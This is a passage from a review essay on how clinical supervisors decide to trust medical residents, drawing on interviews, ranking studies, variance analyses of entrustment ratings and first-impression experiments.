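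The raters scored how useful the comments were, not whether the physician was right about the resident. A physician who knows a resident well might still write two vague lines at the end of a shift. That physician can use the knowledge when deciding whether to leave the room, but the next supervisor will learn almost none of it from the comments.

### Liking, first impressions and unchecked work

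Some of what builds trust early on has little to do with patients. The Amsterdam trainers and trainees talked about whether they "clicked" at the first meeting, and trusted each other more readily when their personalities and ways of working matched. Many of the attendings whom Hauer and colleagues interviewed also judged residents against their own practice. This is a reasonable shortcut if the attending is a good doctor, but if she orders too few tests, a resident who does the same will seem reliable to her, and neither will notice the problem. Some attendings had learned to tell a difference in style from a mistake, and a few admitted that the resident's decision was better than their own would have been.

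In *The introduction of workplace-based assessment into postgraduate medical training in South Africa* (2026), some trainees expected a good relationship with a consultant to raise their marks and a bad one to lower them. The interviews don't show that this happened. Nursing supervisors in *Assessment during clinical education among nursing students using two different assessment instruments* (2024) thought continuity was important for learning but said that getting to know a student could complicate assessment. The more experienced ones saw advantages in having several supervisors assess each student.

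Others believe that closeness improves judgment. One of the viewpoints identified in *Stakeholder perspectives on workplace-based performance assessment* (2017) was that a long relationship makes assessment more accurate, and that working well together doesn't prevent criticism. Whether closeness helps may depend on the supervisor. The faculty and residents interviewed by Lee, Jere and colleagues (2024), in *Observing the arc of progression*, had more confidence in assessments from a continuous supervisor, but warned of bias, especially where the two had never come to trust each other. A resident who spent two years with a supervisor who disliked him would be worse off than one who changed supervisors every month.

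A year of contact also adds little if the supervisor forms a fixed opinion at the start and then mostly notices what confirms it. One Amsterdam trainer called the first impression of a trainee "virtually immutable." That is probably too strong, since another trainer described growing suspicious when a trainee told only success stories while patients or the practice assistant reported otherwise.

The clinic preceptors seemed most concerned about how little they checked. Most started with a high level of trust, even in first-year residents, and kept it until they had a reason not to. But they rarely verified the orders a resident placed after a visit, and often didn't hear how the patient did. One preceptor admitted that when a plan included calling the patient a week later, "I've probably forgotten all about it." The patient might also return months later, when a different preceptor was supervising.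 The preceptor in the earlier blood pressure drug example could find out in April whether the resident had checked the kidneys, but she might well not look.

The preceptors therefore feared that they trusted residents too much. After two years without hearing of a mistake, a preceptor may feel that she knows a resident is reliable, though mistakes may simply not have reached her. One preceptor pointed out that a resident can present a case very well while glossing over things. This preceptor was always surprised by something when joining the resident in the room with the patient, and thought preceptors should do so more often. One of the Dutch supervisors wanted his trainee to feel confident that he could check her records himself, even for patients they didn't discuss, so that he would find anything she missed.

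### Losing trust and regaining it

Hauer and colleagues heard few stories of misplaced trust. These stories tended to involve residents who usually made good decisions but didn't know what to do with a particularly complicated patient and didn't get help promptly. Other residents had seemed more confident than their ability justified, or had tried a procedure above their level without a supervisor present. One attending described a resident's "cowboy kind of attitude," which had shocked even the intensive care attending.

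Most of these were failures of discernment, which routine work hardly tests. A resident can treat 50 patients with pneumonia well without needing to call. The attending learns more from a patient the resident can't manage alone. Hauer and colleagues found that attendings gained trust by watching a resident manage particularly sick patients. Surgeons get such evidence during an operation. According to *Surgeon and trainee perspectives on intraoperative education* (2025), a review of earlier studies, trainees kept surgeons' trust partly by slowing down for important steps and saying when they were concerned, and lost autonomy when they were overconfident.

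When a resident made a decision that the attending wouldn't have made, he could quickly restore her trust by explaining his reasoning, which showed that he had thought about the problem. An explanation helped much less if he had forgotten to do something he had promised.

None of these researchers followed a pair from a breach of trust to its repair, so they can't say how long repair usually takes. A hypothetical example suggests why it could be slow. Suppose an attending thinks there is a 95 percent chance that a resident is careful and does 98 percent of what he promises, and a 5 percent chance that he is careless and does only 80 percent. Then she finds that he never ordered a test he had promised to order. A careless resident is ten times as likely to miss a task, so she should now put the chance that he is careless at about 34 percent. Each completed task she sees lowers that chance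 only a little, since even a careless resident completes most of them. She would have to see 12 in a row before the chance fell below 5 percent. If she checks one task in ten, that would take about 120 tasks, and the rotation may end before then.

Trust would take even longer to recover after a lie, because the attending regains confidence only from reports she verifies, and she can't verify them all.

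Even when trust returns, the resident may not get more freedom. Some of the attendings who began with little trust still found it hard to supervise less once their trust had grown. Gilchrist and colleagues saw the reverse in the attending who thought less of a resident after a delay in overnight care but supervised him as before. In both cases, the attending's supervision changed more slowly than her opinion of the resident. One trainee's mistakes can also make a supervisor more cautious with later trainees. One of the Dutch supervisors said bad experiences made him more alert and inclined to wait and see.

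A resident who has lost one attending's trust may find it easier to start again with another. Attendings who ignore reputations make that possible, but they also miss warnings that might have protected a patient. The clinic preceptors sometimes took a middle course. When a resident worried them, they asked other preceptors whether they had noticed the same thing and discussed how to help.

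## Rankings and reviews on how much character counts against skill

An attending who loses trust in a skilled resident over one lie seems to give honesty more weight than skill. Interviews rarely show how much more, and counting how often people mention each quality doesn't help, as the Chicago interviews showed. Some researchers have therefore asked doctors to rank a trainee's qualities. These rankings come closest to measuring how much each quality counts, although none includes both honesty and technical skill.

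### Ranking 25 qualities

Wijnen-Meijer, van der Schaaf and colleagues (2013), in *Essential facets of competence that enable trust in medical graduates*, asked clinicians with a background in medical education to score 25 "facets of competence" by their importance for entrustment decisions. The list came from the group's earlier Delphi study. In a Delphi study, experts rate items separately, usually see a summary of everyone's answers, and then rate the items again, so they can move toward agreement without one person dominating. The 18 Dutch educators in this one agreed that almost everything mattered, and even the lowest-rated facet averaged 5.45 on a seven-point scale in the second round.

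Ratings like these show little about priorities. For the 2013 study, Wijnen-Meijer and colleagues instead used a forced distribution, in which eight Dutch and eight German educators each had to give five facets a score of 5 (most important), five a 4, and so on down to 1. They gave the highest average score, 4.51, to a "scientifically and empirically grounded method of working." "Knowing and maintaining own personal bounds and possibilities," which is close to discernment, came second with 4.32. Responsibility came eighth and coping with mistakes ninth.

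Truthfulness and conscientiousness were not on the list. Wijnen-Meijer and colleagues assumed that participants would have scored both highly, and pointed out that related facets, such as openness and responsibility, were in the top ten. The assumption may be right, but they didn't test it.

The list also had no facet for technical skill, and the facet closest to medical knowledge was the scientific method of working. Fürstenberg and Harendza (2017) explain in *Differences between medical student and faculty perceptions of the competencies needed* that the facets were meant to be general features that don't depend on the task. The educators therefore ranked knowing one's limits above teamwork, listening and other general qualities, but could not rank it against a technical skill such as placing a central line.

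The sample also had only 16 participants, so one person moving a facet from the bottom category to the top would raise its overall average by a quarter of a point, enough to change its rank. Only 33 percent of the Dutch educators and 22 percent of the German ones responded. All the Dutch participants held academic chairs in medical education and all the Germans had a master's degree in it, which may be why scientific working ranked first.

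A larger study, *Competencies for first year residents* (Fürstenberg, Schick and colleagues, 2017), used the same 25 facets and forced distribution. Of the 952 surgeons and internists invited at three German medical schools, 202 completed the ranking. Fürstenberg and Harendza also gave the exercise to 102 medical students in Hamburg and compared them with 76 Hamburg physicians. These appear to be the same 76 physicians as in the larger study, so only the students' answers add new evidence. The table shows where each group placed some of the facets.

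| Facet | 16 educators | 202 physicians | 102 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Knowing one's own bounds | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Teamwork and collegiality | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Coping with mistakes | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Active listening to patients | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Scientifically grounded working | 1 | 8 | 18 |
| Coping with uncertainty | 24 | 14 | 17 |

Knowing one's own limits ranked near the top in all three groups, while scientific working ranked much lower outside the small group of educators. Responsibility, the facet closest to conscientiousness, rose to first place. These rankings are reasonable evidence that German doctors consider responsibility and knowing one's limits among the most important general qualities in a new resident.

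This ranking is weaker evidence about entrustment. Of the 202 physicians, 95 were residents themselves, and only 73 were department directors or supervising attendings. Those 73 did put responsibility first and knowing one's bounds second. But they were judging how important each facet was for the first year of residency, which isn't quite the same as judging what makes a supervisor willing to let a trainee work unsupervised. Even first-year medical students, who had presumably never supervised a resident, put responsibility first and knowing one's bounds fourth. Part of the agreement may therefore reflect an ideal of the good doctor that people learn long before they have to entrust patients to anyone.

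### Teachers' own criteria

Clinical teachers gave very different answers when they made the list themselves with a particular procedure in mind. In *When to trust our learners?*, Duijn, Welink and colleagues (2018) held one focus group with eight medical teachers and another with nine veterinary teachers in Utrecht. The moderators asked what information the teachers would need before letting a learner do a task without direct supervision. The medical teachers considered a lumbar puncture and the veterinary teachers a caesarean section in a cow, though they could think beyond these examples.

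The groups used the nominal group technique, which keeps the first speaker from setting the agenda. The teachers wrote down ideas in silence for about five minutes, then took turns naming one idea at a time until nobody had a new one. Each teacher then privately ranked their top five ideas, giving 5 points to the most important and 1 to the fifth.

The medical teachers gave 31 of a possible 40 points to knowing when the task is and isn't appropriate. Consistent and predictable behavior came second with 22 points, and seeing the learner do the task came third with 19. Learners' judgment of their own competence got 1 point. One medical teacher wanted to be sure a learner would know when to call a supervisor ("call when panic"), but the group gave that item no points. The veterinary teachers put theoretical knowledge first with 22 points, and gave 9 to the learner's self-judgment and 4 to asking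 for supervision in time. Neither group's list included truthfulness as a separate item.

Discernment came second out of 25 in one study and almost last in another, although ten Cate worked on both. The lumbar puncture may explain some of the difference, because it directs attention to technique. The teachers were also asked for *information*, and they can watch someone do a lumbar puncture much more easily than they can find out whether that person will call for help next month. The scoring also matters, because an item that all eight teachers consider sixth most important gets no points, the same as one that none of them considers important.

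In Mitzman and Way's survey, American pediatric emergency attendings also chose ability far more often than character. When asked what influenced their decision to let a resident do a procedure, 28 ticked their assessment of the resident's ability and 8 ticked the resident's personality. But "personality" is vague, and an attending who would never leave a dishonest resident alone might not think of honesty when she reads it.

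### Personality and the supervision students receive

Rankings show what doctors say they value, whereas *Big five personality traits of medical students and workplace performance* examined whether students with certain traits work more independently. The Big Five traits are extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, openness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and become upset). The analysis covered 880 medical students in their final clinical year in Germany, who answered 15 questions about their personality and reported how closely supervisors had checked them on each of 12 tasks, such as taking a history or drawing up a treatment plan.

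More conscientious students reported slightly more independence on most tasks, but the correlations were never higher than 0.17. The strongest correlation was with neuroticism, as students who worried more reported less independence in drawing up a treatment plan (−0.23). Together, the five personality traits explained between 0.8 and 7.5 percent of the differences in supervision on 11 of the 12 tasks, and almost none on the twelfth, a set of routine procedures such as drawing blood.

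These percentages are much smaller than those in the American study described earlier, where clinicians' ratings of students' skill accounted for about half or more of the variation in their entrustment ratings. The two studies can't be fairly compared, partly because the American clinicians gave both ratings on one form. In the German study, students described their own personalities, and the questionnaire had only three questions on conscientiousness, too few to measure it precisely. Supervisors also respond to the carelessness they notice, which may differ from what students admit in a survey.

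The Big Five don't directly include truthfulness or discernment. The nearest trait is agreeableness, but an agreeable student can still invent a test result. The findings on neuroticism are also hard to interpret, because worried students may have asked their supervisors for some of the checking and so reported less independence. Supervisors in other studies praised trainees for asking for help, so lower independence may sometimes have reflected good judgment.

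### Why a list of qualities doesn't give their weights

Ten Cate and Chen tried to bring such findings together in the 2020 review described earlier. They chose the ten studies that, in their experience, had contributed most to the international discussion. Chen, who had worked on none of them, led the analysis. She grouped the qualities the studies described into themes, which she and ten Cate then refined. The five themes are agency, reliability, integrity, capability and humility, abbreviated as A RICH.

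Capability was the primary condition for trust and accounted for the most qualities on the studies' lists. But the number of qualities is a poor measure of importance, because skill divides into more parts than honesty does. A supervisor can list knowledge, judgment, speed, organization and communication separately, and all of them count toward capability. She would probably mention honesty only once, even if she would never trust a resident who lacked it. The lists also ranged from 3 to 24 qualities, so a study with a long list could contribute many more items to the count.

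The review also can't independently confirm the rankings, because it includes the work of Wijnen-Meijer and colleagues and of Duijn and colleagues. Its themes also combine qualities that supervisors may value very differently. Ten Cate and Chen put knowing one's limits and accepting uncertainty under humility, but the 16 educators had ranked knowing one's limits second and coping with uncertainty 24th.

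Ten Cate and Chen recommended an overall judgment with the five themes in mind, and did not propose adding up scores for each theme. They warned that rating forms could lose much of what supervisors consider. Their recommendation does not settle how a supervisor should judge a resident who is excellent on one theme and poor on another.

### A sum or a threshold

There are two simple ways to combine skill and character. If they add up, a resident can make up for weak character with more skill. If character is a threshold, skill earns no trust at all until the resident's character is good enough. With *S* for skill, *C* for character and *T* for trust, they can be written as:

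Sum: *T* = *aS* + *bC*, where *a* and *b* are the weights.

Threshold: *T* = *S* if *C* is at least *c*, and *T* = 0 otherwise.

Suppose one resident scores 9 for skill and 3 for character, and another scores 6 for both. An attending who adds the scores with equal weight gets 12 for each resident and trusts them equally. An attending who sets a threshold of 5 for character gives the first resident no trust and the second a trust score of 6. If the first resident improves his skill to 10, his sum rises to 13, but he still gets no trust under the threshold rule.

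Rankings can't show which of these rules an attending follows. If nearly all residents are honest enough to pass the threshold, an attending choosing among them will look at their skill and truthfully say that skill matters most to her, even though she may refuse to leave any known liar alone with a patient. The low scores for humility and integrity in the Utrecht focus groups could therefore mean that the teachers cared little about character or that they took it for granted.

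Some supervisors describe something like a threshold for trust rather than a sliding scale. A supervisor interviewed for *Exploring the Failed Implementation of an Entrustable Professional Activities-Based Curriculum*, a study of pediatric residency, believed everything that some residents reported by phone but carefully reconsidered every assessment from others. The supervisor didn't say whether the second group had been dishonest or had shown poor judgment, and the study found that personal sympathy strongly influenced whom supervisors trusted. A threshold may also apply to skill, since even an honest resident shouldn't place a central line alone without hands-on experience. One supervisor interviewed by Al-Sulaiman and colleagues kept even senior trainees under close supervision until their performance reached a certain level.

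Organizational researchers have tested the two rules more directly, using a money game. Each of 328 students started with an imaginary €10 and decided how much to pass to a partner. The amount passed grew eightfold if the partner solved a puzzle and was lost otherwise. The partner had already decided in secret whether to return half of any winnings or keep everything. The students knew how the partner had done on earlier puzzles and whether the partner had shared in an earlier game. The partner was in fact a computer program, so the researchers could vary skill and character separately.

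When the partner had shared before, students passed on an average of €4.29 to a skilled partner and €3.11 to an unskilled one. When the partner had kept everything, skill made no clear difference, with averages of €1.98 and €2.06. The same pattern appeared in two larger experiments, in which people played for lottery tickets. This is evidence against the idea that people simply add character and skill together, because skill would then count as much for a selfish partner as for a generous one. The results don't quite fit a strict threshold for character either, because people still risked some money on partners who had kept everything.

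The researchers then ran a version in which the partner had to return at least a quarter of the winnings. In this version, skill increased how much people would risk by about the same amount for less generous partners as for generous ones. Limiting what a selfish partner can take seems to make people value that partner's skill. By analogy, an attending who can check everything may be willing to use the skills of a resident she doesn't fully trust, but less willing to leave him alone at night.

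The original game differs from clinical supervision in two ways. A partner who keeps everything returns nothing however good he is at puzzles, so players had good reason to ignore his skill, whereas a skilled but dishonest resident still treats many patients well. The game also tested generosity, which is closer to benevolence than to honesty about a blood result. The results show that people can treat character as a condition for valuing skill, but not that attendings do so.

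### Two residents and their errors

Discernment can be worth more than skill even when an attending cares only about the patient's safety. Suppose a resident makes some errors and flags some of them, which means noticing that something may be wrong and telling the attending in time. If she can correct every error that he flags, then:

Unrescued errors = errors × share not flagged.

Resident A makes an error in 10 of 100 cases and flags 9 of those errors. Resident B is more skilled and makes an error in only 5 of 100 cases, but he flags just 1. B makes half as many errors as A but leaves 4 uncorrected, while A leaves 1. To match A while still flagging one error in five, B would have to cut his errors from 5 to 1.25 per 100 cases. He could also match A with no improvement in skill by flagging 4 of his 5 errors.

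The attending might still prefer B, because she sees mainly the errors that residents report. A reports nine errors and B reports one, so if she judges them by that count, she will trust the more dangerous resident. A may also phone her about 20 cases that turn out to be fine, which makes him tiring to supervise. To see that A is safer, she needs to find out what each resident didn't tell her, for instance by checking some of their cases herself.

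The result also depends on what share of flagged errors the supervisor can correct. If she can correct a fraction *r* of them, A leaves 10 − 9*r* errors and B leaves 5 − *r*, so A is safer only if she can correct more than 62.5 percent. On a ward, she can often still replace a patient's potassium. But if a resident can't get oxygen into an anesthetized patient, the supervisor may arrive too late, so avoiding the error matters more than reporting it. This may be one reason why teachers thinking about a procedure put so much weight on skill, while doctors thinking about a resident's whole first year rank knowing one's limits near the top.

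The arithmetic doesn't support a threshold for discernment, though. If the attending can correct every error the residents flag, halving A's errors would prevent half an unrescued error per 100 cases, while halving B's would prevent two. Extra skill is therefore worth more in the resident with poor discernment, who rarely asks for help, which is the opposite of what happened in the money game.

The case for a threshold is stronger for honesty. The calculation assumes that the attending knows roughly how often each resident makes errors and how often he flags them. If a resident lies, the attending can't rely on either number, so she can give his apparent skill little credit until she has checked it herself. Supervisors might therefore reasonably weigh discernment against skill but treat truthfulness as a condition of trust. Whether they do is unknown.

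### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have varied a trainee's honesty, discernment and skill separately and asked attendings how closely they would supervise. Researchers could do this with vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary situations in which they systematically change the details that might matter. *Employee cooperative behavior in organizations* explains that setting these details before anyone answers makes it possible to separate cause from effect. The survey of pediatric critical care attendings described earlier used vignettes but did not vary the fellow's character.

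Another option is a discrete choice experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between described alternatives and researchers infer from their choices how much each feature counts. The method is well established in studies of doctors. The studies covered by *Systematic review and validity assessment of methods used in discrete choice experiments* asked primary care professionals about treatments, the organization of their practices, ways of putting research into practice, and information technology, but apparently not about supervising trainees. In medical education, *Evaluation of urology trainee preferences in didactic education* used a closely related method to learn whether trainees preferred online or in-person teaching, and lectures or case discussions.

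A basic version of this experiment for entrustment would need only eight imaginary residents, covering every combination of high and low skill, honesty and discernment. If skill and character simply add up, attendings should give a dishonest resident as much extra freedom for greater skill as they give an honest one, but if honesty is a threshold, they should give the dishonest resident none. Researchers could also tell half of the attendings that they will be able to check the resident's work, to see whether this makes them more willing to use a skilled resident they don't trust. Attendings would still have an easier task than they do on a ward, because the vignette would have to tell them which residents lie.

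## Surveys and interviews on why supervisors differ

If attendings all read about the same eight imaginary residents, some would probably leave nearly all of them alone with a patient and others hardly any. In the emergency medicine study mentioned earlier, Santen, Wolff and colleagues held two focus groups with faculty and two with residents at one American program. They gave the faculty the names of three real residents and asked why they would trust one more than another. They gave the residents the names of three attendings and asked how each handled autonomy. One attending said that the same resident gets different amounts of freedom from different attendings, and that residents can probably predict how much.

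Santen and colleagues concluded that some faculty are more likely to entrust than others, regardless of the resident, patient or setting. Some were comfortable leaving a junior resident with a very sick patient, while others would not trust a fourth-year resident with a healthier patient. The Utrecht study listed the supervisor as one of several factors, but in Santen and colleagues' account, the effect of all the other factors depends on how the attending responds to them. For example, when the department was busy, some attendings gave residents more freedom and others became more directive. One attending did both, giving more freedom to residents he already trusted and exact instructions to those he didn't.

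The focus groups did not measure anyone's behavior, and some of the differences may come from the hospital rather than the attending. The residents worked at three sites and noticed that they had more autonomy at an under-resourced inner-city hospital than at the university hospital.

Goldszmidt, Faden and colleagues (2015), in *Attending Physician Variability*, kept the case the same. They interviewed 24 attendings at two academic centers in Ontario, who all heard a hypothetical case presentation and responded as though their own team had presented it. The attendings described four styles of supervision:

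- **Direct care.** The attending delegates very little, out of concern for the patient's safety.
- **Empowerment.** The attending wants trainees to become independent, and uses teaching and oversight to keep the care good meanwhile.
- **Mixed practice.** The attending puts patient care before teaching and adjusts to the trainee's competence and to circumstances such as the number of patients.
- **Minimalist.** The attending trusts the senior residents and leaves most of the care and the teaching to them.

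Mixed practice is closest to what the theories of entrustment describe. The interviews suggest that attendings start from different ideas of what their job is. This doesn't prove that the attendings would have treated the same resident differently, because they may have pictured different trainees while listening.

### How much of a rating depends on the supervisor

Researchers can measure how much supervisors differ by taking a large set of ratings and dividing the variance, a measure of how widely the ratings are spread, by source. One part comes from some residents getting higher ratings from everyone, another from some attendings giving everyone lower ratings, and a third from particular pairs, as when an attending who is strict with most residents is generous to one. Much of the rest comes from the patient, the day and chance.

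*Dependability of Entrustable Professional Activity Portfolios in Otorhinolaryngology Residency* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a large study from Taiwan, analyzed 45,526 ratings that 448 faculty members gave to 466 ear, nose and throat residents on a five-level scale of supervision. Differences between residents explained 26.9 percent of the variance. Faculty members' general strictness or generosity explained 10.8 percent, and the pairing of resident and faculty member explained another 10.4 percent. The largest share, 40.1 percent, was residual variance attributed to the single encounter.

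An attending one standard deviation stricter than average rated residents about 0.36 of a level lower on the scale. Ratings for advanced cases were lower than those for routine cases by a similar amount, 0.34 of a level.

Other studies have found very different splits of the variance. *Nuance and Noise*, by Chan, Sherbino and Mercuri, examined 1,498 ratings of second-year emergency medicine residents in Canada, though these rated performance, not supervision. *A pilot study of the generalizability of preclinical entrustment* covered medical students who had not yet started work on the wards. Differences between trainees accounted for most of the variance in *Exploration of validity evidence for core residency entrustable professional activities*, a study of Chinese pediatric residents, but for almost none in *Teaching and assessing intra-operative consultations in competency-based medical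 education*, a small Canadian pathology study by Gomes, Driman and colleagues (2021).

| Ratings | Trainee | Supervisor's general tendency | Pairing of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose and throat residents, Taiwan | 26.9% | 10.8% | 10.4% |
| Emergency residents, Canada (start of year) | about 50% | about 16% | not separated |
| Preclinical medical students | 30.1% | minimal | 26.1% |
| Pediatric residents, China | about 78.5% | no figure given here | no figure given here |
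| Pathology residents, Canada | 5% | not separated | not separated |

These shares depend heavily on who is in the sample. The Taiwanese study combined residents from five different years of training, so some of the 26.9 percent reflects seniority. Among residents in the same year, the attendings' share would be larger. In the pathology study, the average rating was 4.72 out of 5, which left little room for residents to differ. In *How well do workplace-based assessments support summative entrustment decisions?*, Ryan, Gielissen and colleagues analyzed 53,565 assessments of medical students on clinical placements at seven institutions. These students are at much the same stage of training, and in 59 of the 77 analyses, differences between them explained less than 10 percent of the variance.

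In most of these records, different attendings saw the resident with different patients. In *How Reliable are Single-Question Workplace-Based Assessments in Surgery?*, Gates, Krumm and colleagues (2024) instead showed nine faculty members the same six videos of operations. The faculty rated each resident's performance, how far they would entrust the resident, and how much autonomy the resident had. Their agreement was between 0.33 and 0.47, where 1 would be perfect. Six videos are too few for a precise figure, but attendings clearly disagree even when they have watched the same work.

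The variance studies also show how much attendings differ in judging residents, but only indirectly how much they differ in letting residents work alone. An attending may give a resident low marks and still let the resident work alone, and Gilchrist and colleagues found little connection between attendings' opinions of residents and the help they gave.

### Whether experience makes supervisors more trusting

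*How Supervisor Experience Influences Trust, Supervision, and Trainee Learning* (Sheu, Kogan and Hauer, 2017) reanalyzed interviews with attendings and with second- and third-year residents who supervised first-year trainees. The least experienced supervisors focused on whether the trainee had completed each task and tended to supervise too much. Those with somewhat more experience adjusted their supervision to the trainee's skills. The most experienced, all of them attendings, judged the trainee's qualities and behavior as a whole and often gave trainees a lot of freedom.

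The experienced supervisors still checked some details. According to Brady's summary of the study in *What Educators Are Reading*, they had learned when to do so, for example to make sure that a patient could go home safely. An early supervisor might check everything about a patient with pneumonia, while an experienced one might ask only who will follow up the X-ray after discharge.

Sheu and colleagues showed trainees descriptions of the three types. The trainees recognized them and added a fourth, less common type of supervisor, who gives a lot of freedom whether or not they trust the trainee. The trainees attributed this to a lack of time or interest. Such a supervisor may look much like an experienced one who stays away for good reasons.

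Al-Sulaiman and colleagues interviewed Saudi family medicine supervisors who had 2 to 13 years of clinical experience but had all supervised for less than five years. Those with more clinical experience were readier to trust trainees and saw themselves more as guides than as gatekeepers, while those with less talked more about setting clear limits and avoiding complaints. Because all of them were fairly new to supervising, the difference suggests that experience with patients makes supervisors more trusting, but the study can't show how long experience of supervising affects trust.

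Neither study followed the same supervisors over time. Doctors who strongly dislike giving trainees independence may stop teaching early, so the experienced supervisors who remain would be more trusting. Older attendings may also have had more independence in their own training and think it normal. One of the emergency attendings gave residents as much freedom as he could because he believed today's closer supervision had made their training worse.

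### Five explanations

Attendings could differ because of a stable trait, confidence that they can rescue a case, a recent bad outcome, fear of legal trouble, or beliefs about how people learn. Each cause would produce a somewhat different pattern.

A stable trait should make an attending strict or generous with everyone, year after year. Residents' ability to predict an attending's behavior and the 10.8 percent of variance attributable to Taiwanese faculty members, regardless of resident, are consistent with this. But the pairing of faculty member and resident explained almost as much of the variance, and a trait that affects all residents equally can't account for that. A consistent habit could also come from a firm belief about teaching rather than from personality.

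There is more specific evidence for the role of supervisors' confidence in their own skill. An emergency attending said he let residents try again especially when "I can probably get them out of it almost no matter what they do." Sheu and colleagues also found that supervisors' certainty about their own clinical judgment affected how they supervised. This could explain why inexperienced attendings give residents less independence. An attending who has replaced hundreds of misplaced breathing tubes risks little by letting a resident try first, but one who has struggled with them may not be able to fix the problem if the resident fails.

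If confidence depended mainly on the procedure, the same attending should be generous with some tasks and strict with others. In Taiwan, such differences accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variance. This counts against a large effect of this kind, but not strongly, because the tasks were broad (managing patients with ear disease, for instance) and the faculty were specialists who presumably felt competent in most of them. General self-confidence would be part of the 10.8 percent.

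A recent bad outcome should make an attending stricter for a while. The same emergency attending thought that "my last miss probably plays a huge role" in how long he let someone work a problem out. A study that averages an attending's ratings over several years would mostly miss a change that lasted a few weeks, and would count it as leftover variation between encounters, along with differences between patients and everything else. Repeated bad outcomes may have a more permanent effect. A resident described an attending who said he had been "burnt so many times" that he overdid everything, knew it, and would not change. An attending like this looks the same as one who is cautious by personality.

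Fear of blame was prominent in the Saudi interviews, where supervisors were legally responsible for what trainees did. One said that if something went wrong, "it is my name and my career at stake." American emergency residents likewise thought that attendings gave them less freedom when a family seemed likely to complain. But colleagues in one department usually work under the same law, so it could explain why they differ only if they fear it to different degrees. The law should matter more for differences between countries, and perhaps between hospitals, though hospitals explained only about 2 percent of the variance in Taiwan.

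The video study also partly tests whether legal exposure and the ability to rescue explain why supervisors differ. The nine raters watched recordings, so they could not step in and had no patient to answer for, yet they still disagreed. They may have imagined the risks when they decided how far to entrust a resident, but their ratings of performance differed as well. Some of the variation must therefore come from how attendings see and score the work, apart from their willingness to take risks or their concern about liability.

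Beliefs about learning best explain the difference between the direct care and empowerment styles, since attendings with either style want the patient to be safe. Unlike personality traits, these beliefs might change with training or a good argument. But attendings who don't want to be bothered may instead tell an interviewer that "residents learn by doing," because it is a more respectable reason. Santen and colleagues warn that their participants may have wanted to seem supportive of entrustment. One resident described an attending who didn't want information and just wanted the resident to take care of the patient.

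The interviews support a mixture of these explanations. Attendings' confidence that they can rescue the case most clearly explains why trainees' freedom would vary with both experience and task. None of these studies measured all five influences in the same attendings, so their relative sizes are unknown.

### Measuring trust propensity

None of the studies described here measured attendings' trust propensity with a questionnaire and compared the scores with the autonomy those attendings granted. Al-Sulaiman and colleagues inferred a low propensity to trust when supervisors watched even senior trainees closely, but a trusting person who feared a lawsuit might do the same. Santen and colleagues left the effect of an attending's own disposition to future research.

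A good test would measure attendings' propensity to trust before they met the residents, then record how closely they supervised the same residents on similar tasks. It should also measure clinical confidence, because an attending who scores as trusting may simply be a better doctor with less to fear from a resident's mistake.

The Taiwanese figures suggest a limit on what such a test could find. If propensity makes an attending more generous to everyone, it can account for at most the 10.8 percent attributed to faculty members in general, which also includes the effects of self-confidence, beliefs and habits in using the scale. Propensity could still matter more on a resident's first day, when the attending, like the medical students who had seen only a classmate's animated face, has little else to go on.

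### A record from a few supervisors

Many ratings from one attending are weaker evidence about a resident than they seem. Based on the Taiwanese variances, the average of those ratings would typically be off by about half a level however many forms the attending filled in, because the attending's general strictness and attitude to that resident don't average out. That error is nearly as large as the amount by which residents typically differed from the average resident, 0.57 of a level. If nine attendings, the median number in Taiwan, each filled in an equal share of the forms, the error would shrink to about a sixth of a level.

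Having more faculty raters can therefore make up for having fewer ratings. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues estimated that 20 ratings from eight faculty members would meet the same standard of dependability as 30 from six, if the range of tasks and settings stayed the same. Of the residents, 88 percent had at least 30 ratings, but only 71 percent also had them spread over enough faculty members, tasks and settings.

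These numbers don't transfer easily to other programs. *Implementation of core entrustable professional activities* (2026) found that five assessments by five raters were enough for medical students on an internal medicine placement, whereas Ryan and colleagues needed a median of 60 to meet a numerically lower standard. The figure of five is for comparing students with one another, while the 60 is for judging each student against a fixed standard, which is harder because a strict rater can then skew the result more.

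A program could correct for a strict attending by looking at how that attending rates everyone else, but this doesn't remove the effect of pairing a particular attending with a particular trainee. The correction would hardly help with the preclinical students, because pairing explained 26.1 percent of the variance and general strictness explained almost none. Excluding supervisors who know the trainee well might not help either. In that study, ratings from faculty who were familiar with the student were much less dependable than ratings from unfamiliar faculty (0.27 against 0.75), but they agreed better with students' checklist scores from encounters with actors playing patients (a correlation of 0.44 against 0.16). Supervisors who know a student may disagree partly because each has learned something different about the student.

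Familiarity can also keep poor performance out of a resident's record. Some of the pathology supervisors Gomes and colleagues interviewed admitted favoring residents they knew, and supervisors sometimes didn't fill in the form when a resident had done badly. More forms from a friendly supervisor could then make the resident look better without making the record more accurate.

Trainees in the study by Sheu and colleagues often felt powerless to change how closely an attending supervised them, because they feared giving offense and the rotation was short. Goldszmidt and colleagues reported that attendings rarely discussed their supervisory styles with the team. A resident who happens to get several cautious attendings in a row may therefore end the year with lower ratings and less practice at working alone, which gives the next attending a real reason for caution.

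## Experiments on first impressions and misleading cues

The next attending's caution is justified only if the cues behind it are accurate. Interviews can show which cues supervisors use, but not whether those cues mislead them, because nobody in the interview knows how good the trainee was. Some researchers have therefore filmed actors playing trainees in scripted good and bad performances and asked physicians to rate the videos. Most of these experiments grew out of research on examinations. They measure the marks physicians give, and rarely whether a physician would let the trainee treat a patient alone.

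### The first minute

Timothy Wood defines first impressions as judgments about people made very quickly and on very little information. In *Exploring the role of first impressions in rater-based assessments* (2014), he reviewed psychology and education research on them and asked how they might affect the rating of doctors.

In *The Influence of First Impressions on Subsequent Ratings within an OSCE Station*, Wood, Chan and colleagues (2017) showed 23 physician examiners six videos of residents taking a patient's history. (An OSCE is a clinical exam in which candidates move between short tasks, often with actors as patients.) The examiners rated each resident after 60 seconds and again at the end. Their early ratings correlated with experts' ratings at 0.59, but the confidence interval ran from −0.13 to 0.90, so a one-minute impression could be nearly uninformative or very accurate. Correlations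 between early and final ratings ranged from 0.05 to 0.56, depending on the resident.

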